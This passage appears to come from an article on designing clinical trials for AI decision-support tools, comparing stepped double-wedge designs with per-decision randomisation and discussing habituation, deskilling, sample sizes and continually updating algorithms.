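Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. A computer randomly assigns some clinicians to have the tool throughout and some never to have it. Others start using it at different times, and the rest begin with it and lose it at different times. Researchers compare the groups within the same month, so a change in patients or staffing should affect all groups equally. Withdrawing the tool in stages would therefore be a much better test of whether endoscopists lose skill than the Polish colonoscopy study could be.

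Many trials instead randomise each decision, so the same doctor has the tool for one patient and not for the next. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and constant use eventually makes doctors 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether or not it is right. Doctors who see it for only half their patients get half that increase, or 10 points. The other 10 points would add 9 correct decisions per 100 and 1 wrong one, so in the long run the trial understates the benefit of constant use by 8 points. If doctors tire of the tool and ignore it more over time, such a trial overstates the benefit.

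The double-wedge design needs many clinicians because each comparison uses only some of them. In one set of simulations, in which constant use raised agreement by 20 points, it needed about 175 clinicians to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision did. When constant use raised agreement by only 10 points, it needed about 830. The lung-clot study had 389 radiologists across eight sites. A hospital that wants only the global effect can estimate it more efficiently by giving half its clinicians the tool throughout and the other half no tool, but it will not learn about habituation or skill.

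One clinician's complaint about a tool may also discourage colleagues from using it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites or groups when this is likely, as the CONCERN trial did with hospital units.

Their method assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial. Singh and colleagues plan to update their capability scores every week and their reward model every month, so a doctor would be using a different system in month six than in month one. Researchers could test a frozen version, but that would leave out the learning that is the point of the proposal. They could also randomise whole clinics to a system that keeps learning or one that does not, and compare patients' outcomes.
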